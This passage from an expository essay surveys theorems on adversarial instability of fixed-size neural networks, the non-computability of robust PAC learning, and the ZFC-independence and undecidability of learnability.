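The main theorem of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić doesn't concern computability. It says that training with a fixed architecture gives networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist. The order of its conditions matters:

1. There is an infinite family of labelling rules on the unit cube, in any number of dimensions from two upwards.
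2. For each rule and every perturbation budget ε, there is an infinite family of data distributions.
3. For each of these distributions, every fixed network size and every number q, a large enough random sample has the properties below with high probability.

Some network of the fixed size labels the whole sample correctly. Yet for every network of that size, a single perturbation that is shorter than ε and changes at most two coordinates causes errors on at least q of the sample's inputs. A larger network correctly labels the whole sample and every point within some small distance of it.

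The rules in the proof divide the cube into stripes according to the first coordinate, x₁. The label is 1 if a/x₁, rounded up, is odd, and 0 otherwise, where a is a constant between 1/2 and 1. There are infinitely many stripes, and they get thinner towards zero. With a = 1, they look like this:

| Stripe | Range of x₁ | Data point (x₁, x₂) | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | (0.667, 0) | 0 |
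| 2 | 0.333 to 0.5 | (0.4, δ) | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.333 | (0.286, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.25 | (0.222, δ) | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 to 0.01 | (0.00995, δ) | 1 |

The second coordinate is δ for label 1 and 0 for label 0, so even a tiny network can use it to label every data point correctly. But δ is smaller than the adversary's budget, so the adversary can subtract it without changing the true label. This forces the network to rely on x₁.

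Along a straight line, the output of a ReLU network with N₁, N₂, … neurons in its hidden layers consists of at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… straight pieces, and the predicted label can change at most once on each. A large enough sample contains more alternating stripes than a network of fixed size can match, so the network must misclassify some of them. To classify every stripe correctly, the network has to grow with the data, and two neurons per stripe are enough.

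The theorem covers every training method, unlike the results about gradient training failing to find robust networks. For example, adversarial training can't help if the architecture stays the same.

This is a result of the third kind, about the networks people use. It yields misclassified inputs close to some data points, but not to typical ones. For a fixed network, the guaranteed number q grows only as the 2/3 power of the sample size, so its share of the sample shrinks towards zero. Most of the probability is on the widest stripes. A network with 20,000 hidden neurons can handle the first 10,000 stripes, and the rest hold only about 1.1% of the probability, so such a network would withstand the attack in the proof on about 99% of new inputs.

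The proof also requires a sample size of at least about 4 million times [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2). With 14 million examples, the size of ImageNet, the theorem covers only a network with a single hidden neuron, though the argument about stripes would work for much larger ones. The larger network is guaranteed to be stable only within a distance of less than 10⁻⁵⁰ from each data point.

Natural classes hardly resemble these stripes. If x₁ were the brightness of a pixel with 256 levels, only the first 15 stripes would be wider than one level. A network with 255 hidden neurons could label every level correctly, leaving an adversary no errors to exploit. The second coordinate is more realistic. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić identify the network's reliance on it as the root cause of the instability. Tsipras and colleagues similarly suggest that image networks rely on brittle features.

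*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) shows that stability doesn't always require a larger network. For large families of distributions, a network can label all the training and validation data correctly and still be unstable on nearly half of them. A stable network with the same architecture also exists, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one. This result comes much closer to covering typical inputs, but it shows only that training could end at an unstable network, not that it must.

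### Robust learning by a program

Non-computability can also arise when every input is a whole number. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, study learners that must be programs. They allow the adversary's options to be any set of inputs, not just those within a distance ε of the original.

In one example, the adversary can't change odd numbers. It can change an even number 2i to the odd number 2j + 1 if program i, run on its own number, halts within j steps. Running program i for j steps shows whether a change is allowed. The learner has to choose a rule that gives label 1 to one or two even numbers, 0 to all other even numbers, and the same label c to every odd number.

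Suppose half of the data points are the number 2i with label 1, and the other half are 2k with label 0. If program i halts, the adversary can turn 2i into an odd number, so c has to be 1. If program k halts, c has to be 0 for the same reason. If neither halts, either value works. The example excludes pairs where both halt, because no allowed rule would be robust for them. A learner that always found a robust rule would therefore reveal which program halts whenever exactly one does.

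A diagonal argument shows that no program can do this. For any proposed solver, one can write two programs that each run the solver on the pair. If the solver names one of them, that program loops forever and the other halts, so the answer is wrong. If the solver never answers, both programs loop, and the solver fails because it must answer even when neither halts.

A program can learn the rules when there is no adversary, and a learner that doesn't have to be a program can learn them robustly. The theorem is therefore of the second kind, and it does make typical inputs vulnerable. For any program that learns these rules and any sample size, some pair of numbers gives the program more than a one-in-three chance of choosing a rule whose robust risk, by the corrupted-instance definition, is at least 1/2.

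If program i halts, the adversary can replace 2i with any of infinitely many odd numbers, however large, so the allowed changes aren't based on closeness. The example also depends on restricting which rules the learner may choose. A rule that labels 2j + 1 as 1 if program i halts within j steps, and as 0 otherwise, would be robust on these data and easy to compute, but the learner isn't allowed to choose it. Gourdeau and colleagues give another example in which the learner may output any computable rule and still fails. In that example, no rule in the class has to be perfectly robust, and the learner only has to come close to the best one.

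A program can provably learn robustly when the class contains a perfectly robust rule and two other conditions hold. First, a program can list the rules in the class and check whether each one is robust at a given input. Second, the rules have finite VC dimension, and so do the sets of inputs where the adversary can change a rule's answer. For digital images and a fixed distance budget, the robustness check is always possible because each image has finitely many neighbours within that distance.

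In a further example, no program can check every rule, but a learner can still succeed by considering only the rules it can check, because these always include one of the best.

### When the axioms don't settle the answer

*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) proved a result much closer to Gödel's. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for mathematics, and a statement is independent of ZFC if the axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. In the paper's problem, a learner sees random examples from an unknown distribution and has to name a finite set of real numbers that contains nearly as much of the probability as any finite set can.

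This is easy for whole numbers. The learner names every number up to the largest one it has seen, and after many examples, a new one is unlikely to be larger. Real numbers are harder because no list contains them all. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. If it is true, we can order the real numbers so that those before any given number can be put in a list. The learner finds the last example in this order, then applies the whole-number method to the list of numbers before it.

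If a few infinite sizes lie in between, the learner can succeed with more steps of this kind, but if there are infinitely many, no fixed number of steps is enough and the problem isn't learnable. If ZFC is consistent, it is compatible with both possibilities, so it can't settle whether the problem is learnable.

Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, distinguishes this kind of independence from undecidability by a program. The learner here can be any mathematical function, even one that no program could compute. The difficulty also disappears for data on a computer, because every stored number is a finite string of bits. All such strings can be put in one list, so the whole-number method works.

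Like results of the fourth kind, this one limits what mathematicians can prove, but it concerns learnability rather than a classifier's robustness. It involves no perturbations, so it doesn't establish whether typical inputs have misclassified inputs near them.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) gives a new example in classification. The learner sees only positive examples and must choose a rule from a given class. Some of the rules accept everything in a huge set A plus one extra item, called a marker. After seeing several members of A, the learner must guess which marker to include, and a wrong guess can cause many errors. Choosing at random from a long list of markers makes any particular mistake unlikely. A learner without randomness must base its choice on the sample, and for a suitable A, ZFC can't settle whether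 this can work. The problem never arises when the set of possible inputs is countable.

Independence doesn't require such large sets. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no program can decide in general whether a binary classification task is learnable. For any program P, we can build a class of rules that is learnable exactly when P halts, which no program can decide in general. For each n such that P is still running after n steps, the class contains every rule that labels some of the numbers from 1 to n as positive and everything else as negative. If P halts, the class is finite and therefore learnable. If P runs forever, the class includes every possible labelling of every finite set, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

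Deciding learnability would therefore solve the halting problem. Some programs run forever although ZFC can't prove that they do, so ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that the corresponding classes are learnable. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) proves that there are infinitely many such classes, assuming that everything ZFC proves about whole numbers is true.

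No program can decide in general whether a class of rules is robustly learnable. This follows from the same limit for ordinary learning, which is robust learning with a perturbation budget of zero. But a class can be unlearnable even if every rule in it is simple and robust, because the learner may not have enough examples to tell which rule is right.
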